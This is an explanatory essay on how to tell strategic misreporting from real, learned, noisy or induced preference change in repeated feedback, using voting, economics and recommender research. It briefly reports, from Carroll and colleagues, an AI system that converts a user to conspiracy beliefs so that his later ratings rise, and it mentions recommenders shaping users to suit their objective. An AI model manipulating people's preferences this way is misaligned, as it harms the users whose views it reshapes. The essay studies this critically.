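# Telling strategic misreporting from real preference change in repeated feedback

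## What can make a person's reports change over time?

Many systems adjust to people by collecting their feedback repeatedly. Recommenders, which pick songs or videos for a user, collect likes and viewing time. Developers of AI assistants collect ratings of answers, and hospitals ask the same patients the same questions about pain or mood for months. A person's answers often change between rounds. Their preferences may have changed, but they may also have misread the question, learned something new, or worked out that a different answer gets a better result. Economists, survey researchers, voting theorists and computer scientists have tried to tell such explanations apart, with mixed success.

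Suppose ten people in an office share an AI assistant. Every month it asks each of them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much detail they want in its meeting summaries, and it sets the next month's level to the average. Maria answers 50 in January and 80 in June, and the summaries get longer for everybody. Whether they should get longer depends on why Maria changed her answer.

A *report* is what a person tells the system in one round, such as a rating, a ranking, a choice or a "like". The person's *underlying preference* is what they would report if the report had no effect on anything later. This definition excludes only the effects of strategy. Someone with nothing to gain can still make a mistake or be influenced by a number they have just seen, so it helps to imagine that the person also answers carefully. *Longitudinal feedback data* are reports from the same people over several rounds.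 On many platforms, we can only assume that the people are the same, because a household may share one account. An apparent new interest in cartoons, for example, may come from children using the account.

### Eight causes

Maria's preference may really have changed, since she became team lead in April and now needs the detail. *PEARL* (2026), a learning method for users whose tastes drift, treats this kind of change as a burst, in which preferences move quickly and then settle after someone discovers a new field or their life circumstances shift. In one of its simulations, tastes shift during the first three of ten training rounds and then stay fixed. The paper assumes this pattern and does not measure it in people.

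Or she may never have thought about summaries before January, so that her 50 was a guess and she found out what she likes only after reading a few dozen of them. This is value learning, in which a person discovers or forms a preference while answering. The questions themselves can cause it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate chatbot answers on the spot and again an average of about 44 hours later. One participant said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and she took its praise less seriously after that.

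New information about the options can change a person's reports even if their standards stay the same. Maria always wanted summaries that mention every deadline, and in May she discovers that the short ones leave some out. Another participant in the same study, who wanted a correct answer throughout, had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy to her colleagues. When one of them told her that the policy no longer applied, she checked and lowered her rating of the answer.

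Reports can also change because of random error. Maria was late for a train and tapped the slider anywhere. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in the kind of data developers use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that tunes language models to people's judgements. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rater's view of a greeting probably didn't change that much, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the rater had no preference about it to begin with. Smaller inconsistencies are common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated identical comparisons of AI answers after three days and favoured the same side 68.0% of the time.

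People can start using the scale differently, and this is easy to overlook. In January Maria took 100 to mean a full transcript. She has since seen that 100 gets her a page and a half, so she now gives 80 for the length she wanted all along. Health researchers call this *response shift* and have studied it for decades. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, a paper on Dutch happiness surveys, gives the standard example of a person who rates their chronic pain 7 out of 10, goes through the far worse pain of a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the unchanged chronic pain 5. The term goes back to a training course meant to make people less dogmatic. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* recounts that participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course, although in interviews they described it as beneficial. Howard and colleagues,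 who coined the term in 1979, suspected that the course had changed the participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic.

Some kinds of response shift change the preference itself. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes recalibration, where the person's internal standards change, from reprioritization, where some parts of life come to matter more than others, and from reconceptualization, where the person redefines the thing they are rating. Only recalibration is purely a change in how the person uses the scale. A patient who now cares more about family than about mobility has, for most purposes, changed their preferences.

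Anchoring is an unintended pull towards a number or option seen earlier. Suppose the June form displays last month's highest answer, 90, next to the slider. Without noticing, Maria gives an answer closer to 90 than she otherwise would.

Strategic misreporting is deliberate. Maria still wants 50, but the office average is 40, and she has worked out that every ten points she adds to her own answer raise the shared level by one, so she answers 80. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the familiar example of a voter who thinks her favourite candidate cannot win and votes for someone else. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) describe a music-service listener who strategically hides a preference, skipping a "guilty pleasure" song they enjoy for fear of getting dozens like it.

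Misreporting is one form of *strategization*, which is any adjustment of behaviour to how one believes the system learns. A listener who presses "like" more often, but only on songs they do like, strategizes without misreporting. One of Cen and colleagues' participants gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated, by a band they loved, in order to hear similar bands. This misreported their opinion of the song but still gave the system useful information about the genre they liked.

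Finally, the assistant may have changed what Maria wants, which is called induced change. After five months of steadily longer summaries, she is used to them, and short ones now seem to leave too much out. One cause of induced change is the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they encounter often. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) applies this effect to recommenders, with the example of a user who does not care for sports but comes to appreciate sports content after repeatedly being shown it.

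### One line for all of them

All eight causes fit into a single line:

*report = f(underlying preference, what was seen before, belief about how the system uses reports, rounds still to come) + error*

*f* is whatever rule a person uses to turn the four ingredients into an answer, and *error* is the part of the answer that follows no rule.

| Cause | What changes in the line |
|---|---|
| Real change of preference | Underlying preference, for reasons outside the system |
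| Value learning | Underlying preference, which takes shape as the person answers |
| New information about the options | What was seen before, and through it the preference for that option |
| Random error | Error |
| Changed use of the scale | What was seen before, which alters how *f* turns the same preference into a number |
| Anchoring | What was seen before, which pulls the report directly |
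| Strategic misreporting | Belief about how the system uses reports, or rounds still to come |
| Induced change | What was seen before, where the system supplied it, and through it the underlying preference |

"What was seen before" is the awkward term in this table because it can change a person's report in two ways. It can change the report without changing the preference, as an anchor does, or it can change the preference, which then changes the report.

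If a person responds strategically, their reports can also change with their beliefs about the algorithm and the number of rounds left. In Cen and colleagues' model, a naive user responds to each song or video in whichever way benefits them most right now, while a strategic user picks the plan that benefits them most over all the rounds, given what they believe about the algorithm. When only one round is left, the two behave identically because there is no later recommendation to influence.

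A user's belief about how the system uses her feedback matters as much as her horizon. She may enjoy a cat video but not want a feed full of cats. If she thinks the platform tracks viewing time, she stops watching early. If she thinks it counts only likes, she can watch to the end and withhold the like. Her taste is the same in both cases. Maria's exaggeration also depends on her belief that the assistant averages the answers. If it had used the median, the middle answer of the ten, she could not have brought the level closer to her wish by misreporting. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* makes this point about anyone whose only goal is to bring the result closer to their wish.

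### Why the cause matters to the system

A system that acts on a person's answers has to identify why they changed, because the sensible response depends on the cause. It should follow a real change, average out noise, discount a strategic shift, and perhaps not treat an induced change as guidance at all. A system that only predicts next month's answer might work without identifying the cause.

Mistaking one cause of change for another can lead a system to respond too little or too much. Suppose Maria reports 50 five times and then 80. If her preference has really changed, a system that averages her reports lands on 55 and serves her badly for months. If the 80 was a slip, a system that trusts the latest report overshoots by 30 points. A system that discounts reports it considers strategic harms honest people whose needs did change but whom it takes for schemers.

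In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to choose, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Some participants considered fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case an AI system should learn from their earlier, more careful choices. Or they may have worked out what they thought was important, in which case the later choices are the better guide. Some training methods give recent choices more weight, and others tolerate noisy ones. Choosing between these methods requires knowing why the choices changed, which Keswani and colleagues found hard to determine for any single participant, even with repeated choices.

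Even when a preference has really changed, it can be unclear whether the old or the new one should count. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), a theoretical paper on how people decide what to learn about before they choose, suggests that this depends on the reason for the change. The new preference seems the right standard after an illness or the birth of a child, but the old one seems right when a person has merely given in to temptation. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a case that falls between the two, in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and some time later tells it to forget that and order fast food.

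Change that the system itself induces is harder still to handle. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially values this exposure at −100, but once it has made him a believer, he values each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's evaluations as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two rounds, and his later reports will look like satisfaction. Using Bob's initial preferences throughout seems safer, but if he already believed in conspiracies at the start, the system would feed them to him forever. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome, so the numbers alone cannot determine whether Bob's earlier or later preferences should count. They compared eight ways of defining the system's goal, and each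 one either encouraged influence that people might object to or made the system too cautious to be of much use.

### Identification and exclusion restrictions

Economists and statisticians use *identification* to mean that the data and stated assumptions together allow only one explanation or value. If two friends split a restaurant bill of 50, someone who sees only the total cannot work out what each of them paid, and seeing a hundred more totals would not help. Maria's 30 extra points are a similar total. They could be all real change, all exaggeration, or 10 of one and 20 of the other. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes the same difficulty for recommenders that keep learning from behaviour. The system may have learned about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have taught them to behave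 in ways that suit its objective, and it becomes hard to tell which.

Additional assumptions can help distinguish the two explanations. An *exclusion restriction* is the assumption that some factor affects one cause and not another. Suppose the office announces that it won't use July's ratings. The announcement removes Maria's incentive to exaggerate and presumably doesn't change her taste for detail. If she goes back to 50, she probably gave the 80 strategically. Cen and colleagues rely on this logic. In their model, strategic behaviour depends on what the user believes about the algorithm and on how many rounds remain, while honest behaviour depends on neither. A researcher can therefore test for strategic behaviour by varying the belief and holding everything else fixed, and Cen and colleagues found a difference when they did this.

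The assumption that the announcement changes only Maria's incentive can fail. If she is told that her rating won't be used, she may stop paying attention and tap anywhere, which would also change the error in her ratings.

A person's reports can also change for more than one reason at once. Maria could have come to want 60 and be saying 80 to get it. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that their categories of response overlap and that sorting answers into them takes judgement. *Response shifting*, a 2026 synthesis of 14 interview-based health studies, found that patients who redefined what they were rating commonly changed their priorities too. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives a numerical example in an imagined conversation. Bill rated his pain 8 before radiation therapy and 5 after it. When his clinician asks about the difference, he compares the two scores and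 decides that the first should have been a 6. If he is right, two of the three points come from recalibration and one from relief, which the clinician learns only by asking him.

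## What would a strategic person report, round by round?

A person who wants to steer a system by misreporting has to decide how far to go. If the system averages everyone's reports, she can work this out with school algebra. Suppose *n* people each report a number, the setting becomes the average, and the other *n* − 1 people report *m* on average. If she reports *x*, the setting is (*x* + (*n* − 1)*m*)/*n*. She wants this to equal her own ideal, *θ*, and solving for *x* gives

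*x = nθ − (n − 1)m*

If the answer lies beyond one end of the scale, she reports that end, which brings the setting as close to *θ* as the scale allows.

The formula is the same as *θ* + (*n* − 1)(*θ* − *m*). She starts from her honest answer and adds the gap between her ideal and the others' average, multiplied by the number of other people. If that gap is one point, she exaggerates by four points in a group of five and by 99 points in a group of a hundred, so in the larger group almost anyone who disagrees ends up at one end of the scale. Maria, from the office of ten, wants 50. If her nine colleagues average 40, the formula gives 140, which the slider cuts to 100, so her 80 was a mild exaggeration by comparison.

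Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, give a version for groups in which some people count for more than others, with taxes in mind. Households in Ontario, for example, can choose whether their property taxes fund the public or the separate school board, so the final split is an average that gives larger taxpayers more weight. To find her best report, a person subtracts the weighted sum of the others' reports from her ideal and divides the result by her own weight.

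### Ten, then eight

Five colleagues share a setting that runs from 0 to 10. The system sets it to the average of all reports from every round so far. One of the five, Ines, wants 7 throughout. The other four report 6 on average in round one and 7 in round two.

In round one the formula gives 5 × 7 − 4 × 6 = 11, so Ines reports 10. The five reports add up to 34 and the setting is 6.8. In round two the system averages ten reports, which must add up to 70 for the setting to be 7. The round-one reports total 34 and her colleagues' new reports total 28, so Ines reports the remaining 8. Renault and Trannoy's version gives the same answer. Her new report has a weight of 1/10, the other nine contribute 6.2 to the average, and (7 − 6.2) ÷ 1/10 = 8.

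| | Others' average | Ines reports | Setting | Setting if she had been honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 6 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Round two | 7 | 8 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

Her reports fell by two points although her view never changed, and someone who had come to like the feature less could have given the same two reports. Most of the fall happened because her colleagues raised their reports. Had they stayed at 6, the formula would have given 12 in round two and she would have reported 10 again. She reports 8 rather than her honest 7 because the total in round one was one point short of the 35 she needed, and she is now making up that point.

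Ines's reports also depend on how much weight the system gives to old data. If it had discarded round one and averaged only the current reports, she would have answered 10 and then 7. She normally has to answer before she sees her colleagues' reports, so her answer depends on what she expects them to say. If she had expected their reports to average 6.5 in round one, she would have reported 9.

### When the others are strategic as well

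Ines did well because her colleagues didn't react. Suppose all four want 6 and are just as calculating. When Ines reports 10, they each lower their report to 5, and the setting is 6. Ines would now like to report 15, but the scale stops at 10. She ends up slightly worse off than if all five had been honest, which would have given 6.2.

Renault and Trannoy prove that this kind of contest has exactly one resting point, a setting at which nobody can gain by changing their own report. They assume that each person has a single favourite setting and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. Everyone whose ideal is above the resting point reports the top of the scale, and everyone whose ideal is below it reports the bottom. Only people whose ideal coincides with it may report something in between. Four people with ideals of 2, 4, 6 and 8 therefore report 0, 0, 10 and 10, and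 the setting is 5, which happens to be what honest reports would have produced. With ideals of 9, 3, 3 and 3, honest reports would produce 4.5, but strategic reports produce 3. For very large groups, Renault and Trannoy (2011) calculated that if the average ideal is in the middle of the scale, the strategic outcome lies within about a fifth of the scale's length on either side.

The setting may therefore turn out tolerably well even though the individual reports are very weak evidence of what people prefer. Someone who already reports 10 cannot raise her report when her ideal rises from 7 to 9. A report can also swing across the whole scale while the ideal stays the same. In a group of a hundred, a person with an ideal of 7 should report 10 if the others average 6.9, and 0 if they average 7.1.

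People behave this way at least some of the time. In the laboratory experiment in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), participants proposed how to divide a fixed budget between several projects. When the experimenters used the average of the proposals and the best strategy was easy to identify, participants made the extreme proposals that theory predicts. The formula is a less certain guide to what people will report when the best strategy is hard to work out.

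### How many rounds are left

In Ines's example, the best answer for the current round was also the best preparation for the next one, but the two can differ. Suppose her colleagues report 7 in round one and she expects them to drop to 6 in round two. If round one were the only round, she would honestly answer 7 and get exactly what she wants. But if there is a second round, even a 10 would then bring the setting only to 6.9. If she reports 8 in round one, she has to accept a setting of 7.2 for now, but she can then reach 7 in round two. Any report between 7 and 8 is a compromise, and her choice depends on how much she cares about each round.

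Early reports also give a strategist more influence when the system averages every report it has collected. Over ten rounds with five people, one extra point in the first report raises the first setting by 1/5, the second by 1/10, and so on down to 1/50 for the tenth, a total of about 0.59 points. One extra point in the last report raises only the tenth setting, by 0.02. This is a reason for *early exaggeration*, an extreme first report meant to fix the system's starting estimate. Exaggeration need not fade in later rounds, though, because late reports have so little weight that a person who is still dissatisfied has to exaggerate more to achieve anything. In round ten, moving the setting by 0.1 takes five extra points.

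A user can have reason to exaggerate early even when nobody else is giving feedback. Suppose a cautious personal assistant starts with a default estimate of 5 and moves only halfway towards whatever its user reports. If she wants 7, she reports 9 first, which moves the estimate to 7. She can then report honestly because the estimate is already where she wants it, so her reports run 9, 7, 7, 7.

In the last round, a strategic person can no longer gain by influencing later rounds, but still has a reason to misreport unless the report has no consequences at all. Ines had such a reason when she reported 8 in the final round, because that round's setting depended on her answer. If the office then collected a third set of answers purely for its records, she would have nothing to gain by misreporting and, if she answered carefully, would report 7.

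### Naive and forward-looking policies

On a film or music service, these two motives are easier to separate, because the film is already on the screen when the viewer reacts, so the reaction can change only what comes later. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) formalizes the contrast between naive and strategic users. Here *Z* is what the platform shows, *B* is what the user does in response, and *U*(*Z*, *B*) is what the user gets out of it.

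- A naive user, on seeing *Z*, chooses the *B* that makes *U*(*Z*, *B*) as large as possible.
- A strategic user chooses a whole policy, which is a rule for responding to everything the platform might show. For each policy she works out what the platform would eventually conclude about her and what it would then recommend. She picks the policy with the highest average *U* in that long run, minus a cost for the effort of departing from naive behaviour. If the platform could settle on more than one conclusion, she judges a policy by the worst of them.

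Only the strategic user's responses depend on the platform's algorithm, as Cen and colleagues illustrate with horror films and comedies. The platform recognises three types of viewer: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy, and those who click on both. Suppose a viewer, Leo, enjoys 80% of the horror films and 10% of the comedies in a catalogue with equal numbers of each. If he is naive, he clicks on everything he enjoys. Even a few clicks on comedies rule out the horror-only type, so the platform classifies him as "both" and fills half his feed with comedies, and he enjoys 45% of what he sees. If he is strategic, he doesn't click on any comedies, even those he would enjoy. The platform then classifies him as horror-only and shows him horror 99% of the time, so he enjoys about 79% of what he sees.

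The platform gains too, since Leo clicks more often, but it has wrongly concluded that he never likes comedies. Cen and colleagues show that such data can mislead a platform that wants to predict how users would respond to a different algorithm. If the platform introduced a fourth type, for horror fans who like the occasional comedy, Leo might click on comedies for the first time. An analyst who didn't know about the redesign could easily mistake this for a new taste.

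Their idealized strategic user knows exactly how the platform works and cares only about the long-run outcome, so the model has no last round. Because she doesn't mind when the benefit arrives, a platform can't solve the problem by waiting to use new data. A long enough delay would help in a model where people value later rewards less. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues tests a version of the model with a limited number of rounds.

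### Understating early: the ratchet effect

So far the strategist has wanted to pull the system towards her ideal. But sometimes a good report brings higher demands, which gives her a reason to start low. Economists noticed this in planned economies, where planners set next year's production target partly by this year's output. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) describes how a firm has to weigh the higher reward for performing well now against the harder target it will face afterwards. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* gives the similar example of sales staff whose bonus depends on beating a quota that the employer adjusts to past sales.

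The standard analysis is *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; journal version 1985). A planner deals with a firm for two years without knowing whether the firm is strong or weak. At the start of each year, the planner announces how much it will pay for output. It can't commit in advance to ignoring what it learns in the first year. So if a strong firm produces as much as suits it in year one, the planner recognises it as strong and sets terms for year two that leave it no surplus. The strong firm can avoid this by producing only as much as a weak firm would.

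Suppose that copying the weak firm costs the strong firm 25 in profit this year but earns it 50 next year if the planner believes it is weak. Hiding is then worthwhile if the firm values next year's profit at more than half of this year's. The planner knows this, so a low output doesn't fully convince it that the firm is weak, and the gain from hiding shrinks. Freixas and colleagues show that, under a given first-year payment scheme, the strong firm reveals itself if the future matters little to it, always hides if the future matters a great deal, and hides some of the time in between. In the second year there is no later target to worry about, so the firm produces whatever is best under that year's terms.

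The planner can encourage the strong firm to reveal itself by paying more per unit in the first year than it would if there were only one year, but this may not be enough. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) finds that, in a related model, no first-period scheme gets every type to reveal itself.

The reasoning about firms' output also applies to ordinary feedback. A customer who suspects that a support service gives less attention to people who are already satisfied might rate good months 6 when her honest rating is 9, and give the 9 only when her contract is about to end. Her ratings would look like growing satisfaction. Strategic misreporting therefore has no typical direction, since Ines's reports fell and this customer's rose, although neither of them changed her mind.

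### Lies that fit together

*Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) shows how voters can lie over many questions without contradicting themselves. An organiser asks one voter at a time which of two candidates they prefer, and before each question tells them which candidates can still win. If a voter says they prefer A to B and B to C, the organiser infers that they prefer A to C, and so would notice a contradiction at once. The winner is the candidate with the most points under the Borda rule, which with three candidates gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third.

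Suppose a group is choosing a restaurant, and Sam prefers Thai to Greek and Greek to Italian. Thai can no longer win. When the organiser asks whether he prefers Thai or Greek, Sam falsely says Greek. This puts Greek first and Thai second in the ranking the organiser is building for him, so Greek will get two points more than Italian from Sam instead of one. From then on, Sam answers as if his ranking were Greek, Thai, Italian, so his answers are consistent with each other even though that isn't his real ranking. When the organiser asks about Thai and Italian, for example, he says Thai, which is true.

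Sam can change the false ranking later, as long as the new one agrees with everything he has already said. In Naamani-Dery and colleagues' model, a voter lies only if the lie might improve the result for her and can't make it worse, and she changes her current ranking as little as possible. They prove that such a voter never reverses the order of two candidates who can both still win. Instead, she moves other candidates to widen the gaps between the possible winners. Her answers comparing possible winners are therefore truthful, and any false answer involves a candidate who can no longer win.

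Naamani-Dery and colleagues then simulated voters who took every such opportunity, using real people's rankings of sushi, T-shirts and university courses. The simulated voters lied on only 0.3% to 0.5% of questions on average, and on no more than 1.14% in any setting. In the worst case, when the organiser chose questions at random, these lies changed the winner in 9% to 16% of runs, depending on the data. Naamani-Dery and colleagues consider this a small threat, but it is less reassuring for anyone trying to detect strategy, because a handful of false answers can change a result without leaving any inconsistency behind. However, the simulated voters were short-sighted and assumed that everybody else was honest, so we can't infer from these figures how often real people would lie.

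### First reports that prepare for later ones

A first report can also affect how other people will judge the second. Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, models two forecasters who each report twice on a yes-or-no question. Between reports, each gets new private evidence, and a platform may show one forecaster the other's first report. Once the answer is known, the market pays each forecaster according to how able their two reports make them look.

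A forecaster in this position has two reasons to misstate her first opinion. The market judges her final forecast against a record that includes her first report. If she is the one who may see her colleague's view, her first report also determines whether that view counts as agreement, and so may change what the platform shows her. Lukyanov derives conditions under which honesty is still the better choice. One set requires, among other things, that the less able forecasters' second piece of evidence be at least as reliable as their first, and that the more able gain relatively more from the second. Honesty is then the better choice because, among forecasters whose final answer is wrong, the market thinks better of those who were right at first. Without such conditions, the first report may not be honest.

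Even when first reports are honest, second reports may not be. A less able forecaster whose new evidence contradicts her first opinion sometimes repeats that opinion anyway, because standing by a forecast that turns out to be right looks like good judgement. Her report stays the same although her view has changed, the reverse of what happened with Ines. The result is theoretical, and the forecasters in this model care about their reputation, not about steering a system. Still, it means that steady reports don't prove a steady opinion when people expect others to judge them by their record.

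## Why do the reports alone not reveal the cause?

Ines and four colleagues share a setting from 0 to 10. The system sets it to the average of everyone's reports from all rounds so far. Ines reported 10 in round one, when the others averaged 6, and 8 in round two, when they averaged 7. She wanted 7 throughout and chose her reports to move the average toward it. But someone who knows only her reports and the displayed settings could explain her reports in at least three other ways that fit exactly.

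Her taste may have fallen from 10 to 8, with an honest report each time. Or she may have wanted 9 all along and made an error of +1 in the first round and −1 in the second. Anchoring would also work. Suppose she wants 10 and said so in round one, before there was any setting to see. The system then displayed the setting of 6.8, and her second answer moved part of the way towards it. If *w* is the weight of this pull, her second report is

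*(1 − w) × 10 + w × 6.8 = 10 − 3.2w*

which equals 8 when *w* is 0.625. A pull that strong may seem implausible, but we could only judge that from what we know about other people or other occasions. Ines's two reports can't tell us.

The explanations lead to different advice for round three. The table covers the case where her colleagues average 7 again and she sees the round-two setting, 7.0, before she answers.

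| Explanation | What Ines wants now | Her expected third report | What a system serving her should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her taste fell | 8 | 8 | Follow the latest report |
| Stable taste with errors | 9 | About 9 | Average her reports |
| Pull towards the displayed setting | 10 | 8.125 | Hide the setting and ask again |
| Strategy | 7 | 7 | Aim below both reports |

The system has no safe compromise, because raising its estimate above 8 to correct for anchoring would move the estimate further from what she wants if she is strategic.

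A third report doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose she reports 7, as the strategic explanation predicts. Her taste may have fallen again, she may have a stable taste of 8⅓ with errors of +1⅔, −⅓ and −1⅓, or the pull may have grown from 0.625 to 1. If she reported 8 instead, the strategic explanation would also survive, because 8 is her best third report if she expects her colleagues to average 6.75 in that round. Every round adds one number to explain, but it also adds a new taste, error, weight or expectation that we can adjust to fit that number.

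### Any behaviour fits some set of goals

If preferences may change freely, honest reporting fits every possible sequence of reports, because we can set the person's preference in each round equal to their report. This works as well for 3, 9, 0 and 10 as it does for 10 and 8, so a perfect fit is no evidence of honesty.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers a person's goals from their behaviour. They model the person as a *reward function*, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a *planner*, the rule that turns those values into actions. The observer sees only the *policy*, which is what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including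 what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more data would not help.

Even so, every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three specific ways to split a policy, which look like this for Ines:

- She has no preferences and mechanically says 10 and then 8.
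- She values saying exactly what she says, and always picks the action she values most.
- She hates saying exactly what she says, and always picks the action she values least.

A system can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply, implies that whatever the system does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

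### Why choosing the simplest explanation does not help

All three descriptions of Ines are contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy by measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

If a planner and reward function fit the policy, a computer can reproduce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The three contrived pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, since a few extra lines of code turn "she does this" into "she does this and values nothing". They are therefore among the simplest explanations, and a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude them.

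Choosing the simpler explanation also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Suppose Ines wants the setting as close to 7 as possible and picks the best report for that purpose. We could also say that she wants it as far from 7 as possible and always picks the worst report for achieving that. Both descriptions give the same reports, and because turning one into the other takes little more than two minus signs, they are about equally simple.

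Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person is considerably more complex than the contrived ones. It would have to include the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, on which people disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier opinions. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help, because contrived pairs still pass when Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting the program's running time or limiting the complexity of the goals or the planner separately.

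One objection to this part of the argument is that a realistic account may be very complex and still be the simplest one that fits. If people's behaviour comes from goals and planning, the shortest program that reproduces it may have to contain both. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would need the same program plus a few lines. Physics seems to face the same difficulty, since we could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that merely lists everything that happened, yet physicists use simplicity successfully.

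The objection weakens the unproved claim, but it doesn't solve the problem of opposite goals. Adding two cancelling minus signs to a physical law leaves its predictions unchanged, so a physicist can use either version. A system that only has to predict Ines's reports can likewise assume either goal. But a system that has to serve her must choose between a setting of 7 and a setting as far from 7 as possible.

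Still, people judge each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone. They also cite an early attempt to use one, a learning method that initially treats people as choosing well apart from random error and then adapts to their systematic mistakes.

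Their poker example shows how such assumptions work. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob could beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The call fits both combinations of goal and belief. Watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards would show which combination is right, as long as we assume that her goal stays the same.

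Looking inside her head might also help if it showed us whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's face. But we would first need to know what her brain activity represents. Commenting on a later post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would be enough. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

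Induced preference change raises the same difficulty. Suppose someone starts buying a product after seeing manipulative advertisements. We could say that she has a new goal and pursues it sensibly, or that her goal is unchanged and the advertisements have made her act against it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both descriptions fit her behaviour before and after the advertisements. They think the second is usually far more plausible, but that judgement is a normative assumption.

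### Taste and patience

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to estimate what people want from decisions about education, work and retirement. They use *dynamic discrete choice models*, in which a person repeatedly picks from a list of options and considers how each pick will affect later ones. These models include a *discount factor*, *β*, which measures patience. Someone with a *β* of 0 cares only about the present, while someone with a *β* close to 1 cares almost as much about the next period as about this one. The value of an option is

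*value = payoff now + β × expected value of what follows*

A person's choices reveal something about the total value, but they don't show how much comes from each part.

Suppose a viewer is deciding whether to "like" a cat video. We can infer from how often she presses the button that a like is worth one point less to her than no like, and we know that a like would make her next recommendations worse by four points. If *u* is the value to her of pressing the button itself, then *u* − 4*β* = −1. If *β* is 0, *u* is −1 and she doesn't want to endorse the video. If *β* is 0.9, *u* is 2.6, so she would like to endorse it but holds back to avoid worse recommendations.

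A like can affect only later recommendations, so whether we should call her strategic depends on how patient she is. Patience matters less for Ines, whose report also changes the current setting.

John Rust showed in 1994 that researchers can't recover the discount factor in these models without additional restrictions. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that a researcher has to fix the discount factor, the distribution of random influences on choice, and the person's tastes for one reference option, both now and later, to get a single set of tastes for the other options from the data. Fixing those three things differently gives another set that fits the data just as well.

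If tastes are unrestricted, every model of a forward-looking person fits the data exactly as well as some model of a person who ignores the future. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) and Magnac and Thesmar trace this result to Charles Manski's 1993 work. It makes strategy especially hard to detect, because for every viewer who withholds likes to protect her feed, we can describe a sincere viewer with different tastes who would behave identically.

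Magnac and Thesmar also assume that people correctly understand how their choices affect the future, which is a strong assumption about someone using a recommender. If our viewer wrongly believes that she will lose eight points by giving a like, a *β* of 0.25 and a *u* of 1 also fit her behaviour. In that case, a researcher who assumed that she knew the true loss would think she was much more patient than she is.

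An exclusion restriction can help. Suppose there is a second situation in which a like would cost her only two points, and her choices show that she is then indifferent between pressing and not pressing. If her taste for the video is the same in both situations, we have two equations:

*u − 4β = −1*

*u − 2β = 0*

Subtracting the first from the second gives 2*β* = 1, so *β* is 0.5 and *u* is 1. Magnac and Thesmar prove that a restriction based on this principle can identify the discount factor in their model if the later consequences differ suitably between the two situations.

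When a like affects recommendations on more than one later day, one restriction may not be enough to determine *β*. Suppose that a like on Monday has no later effect, while a like on Tuesday makes Wednesday's recommendations five points better and Thursday's five points worse. If the viewer's taste for pressing is the same on both days, but her choices show that a like is worth 0.8 points more to her on Tuesday, then 5*β* − 5*β*² = 0.8. This equation has two solutions, 0.2 and 0.8, so she could be very impatient or fairly patient. Abbring and Daljord (2020) show that exclusion restrictions in general leave a set of possible values for *β* that may have more than one member.

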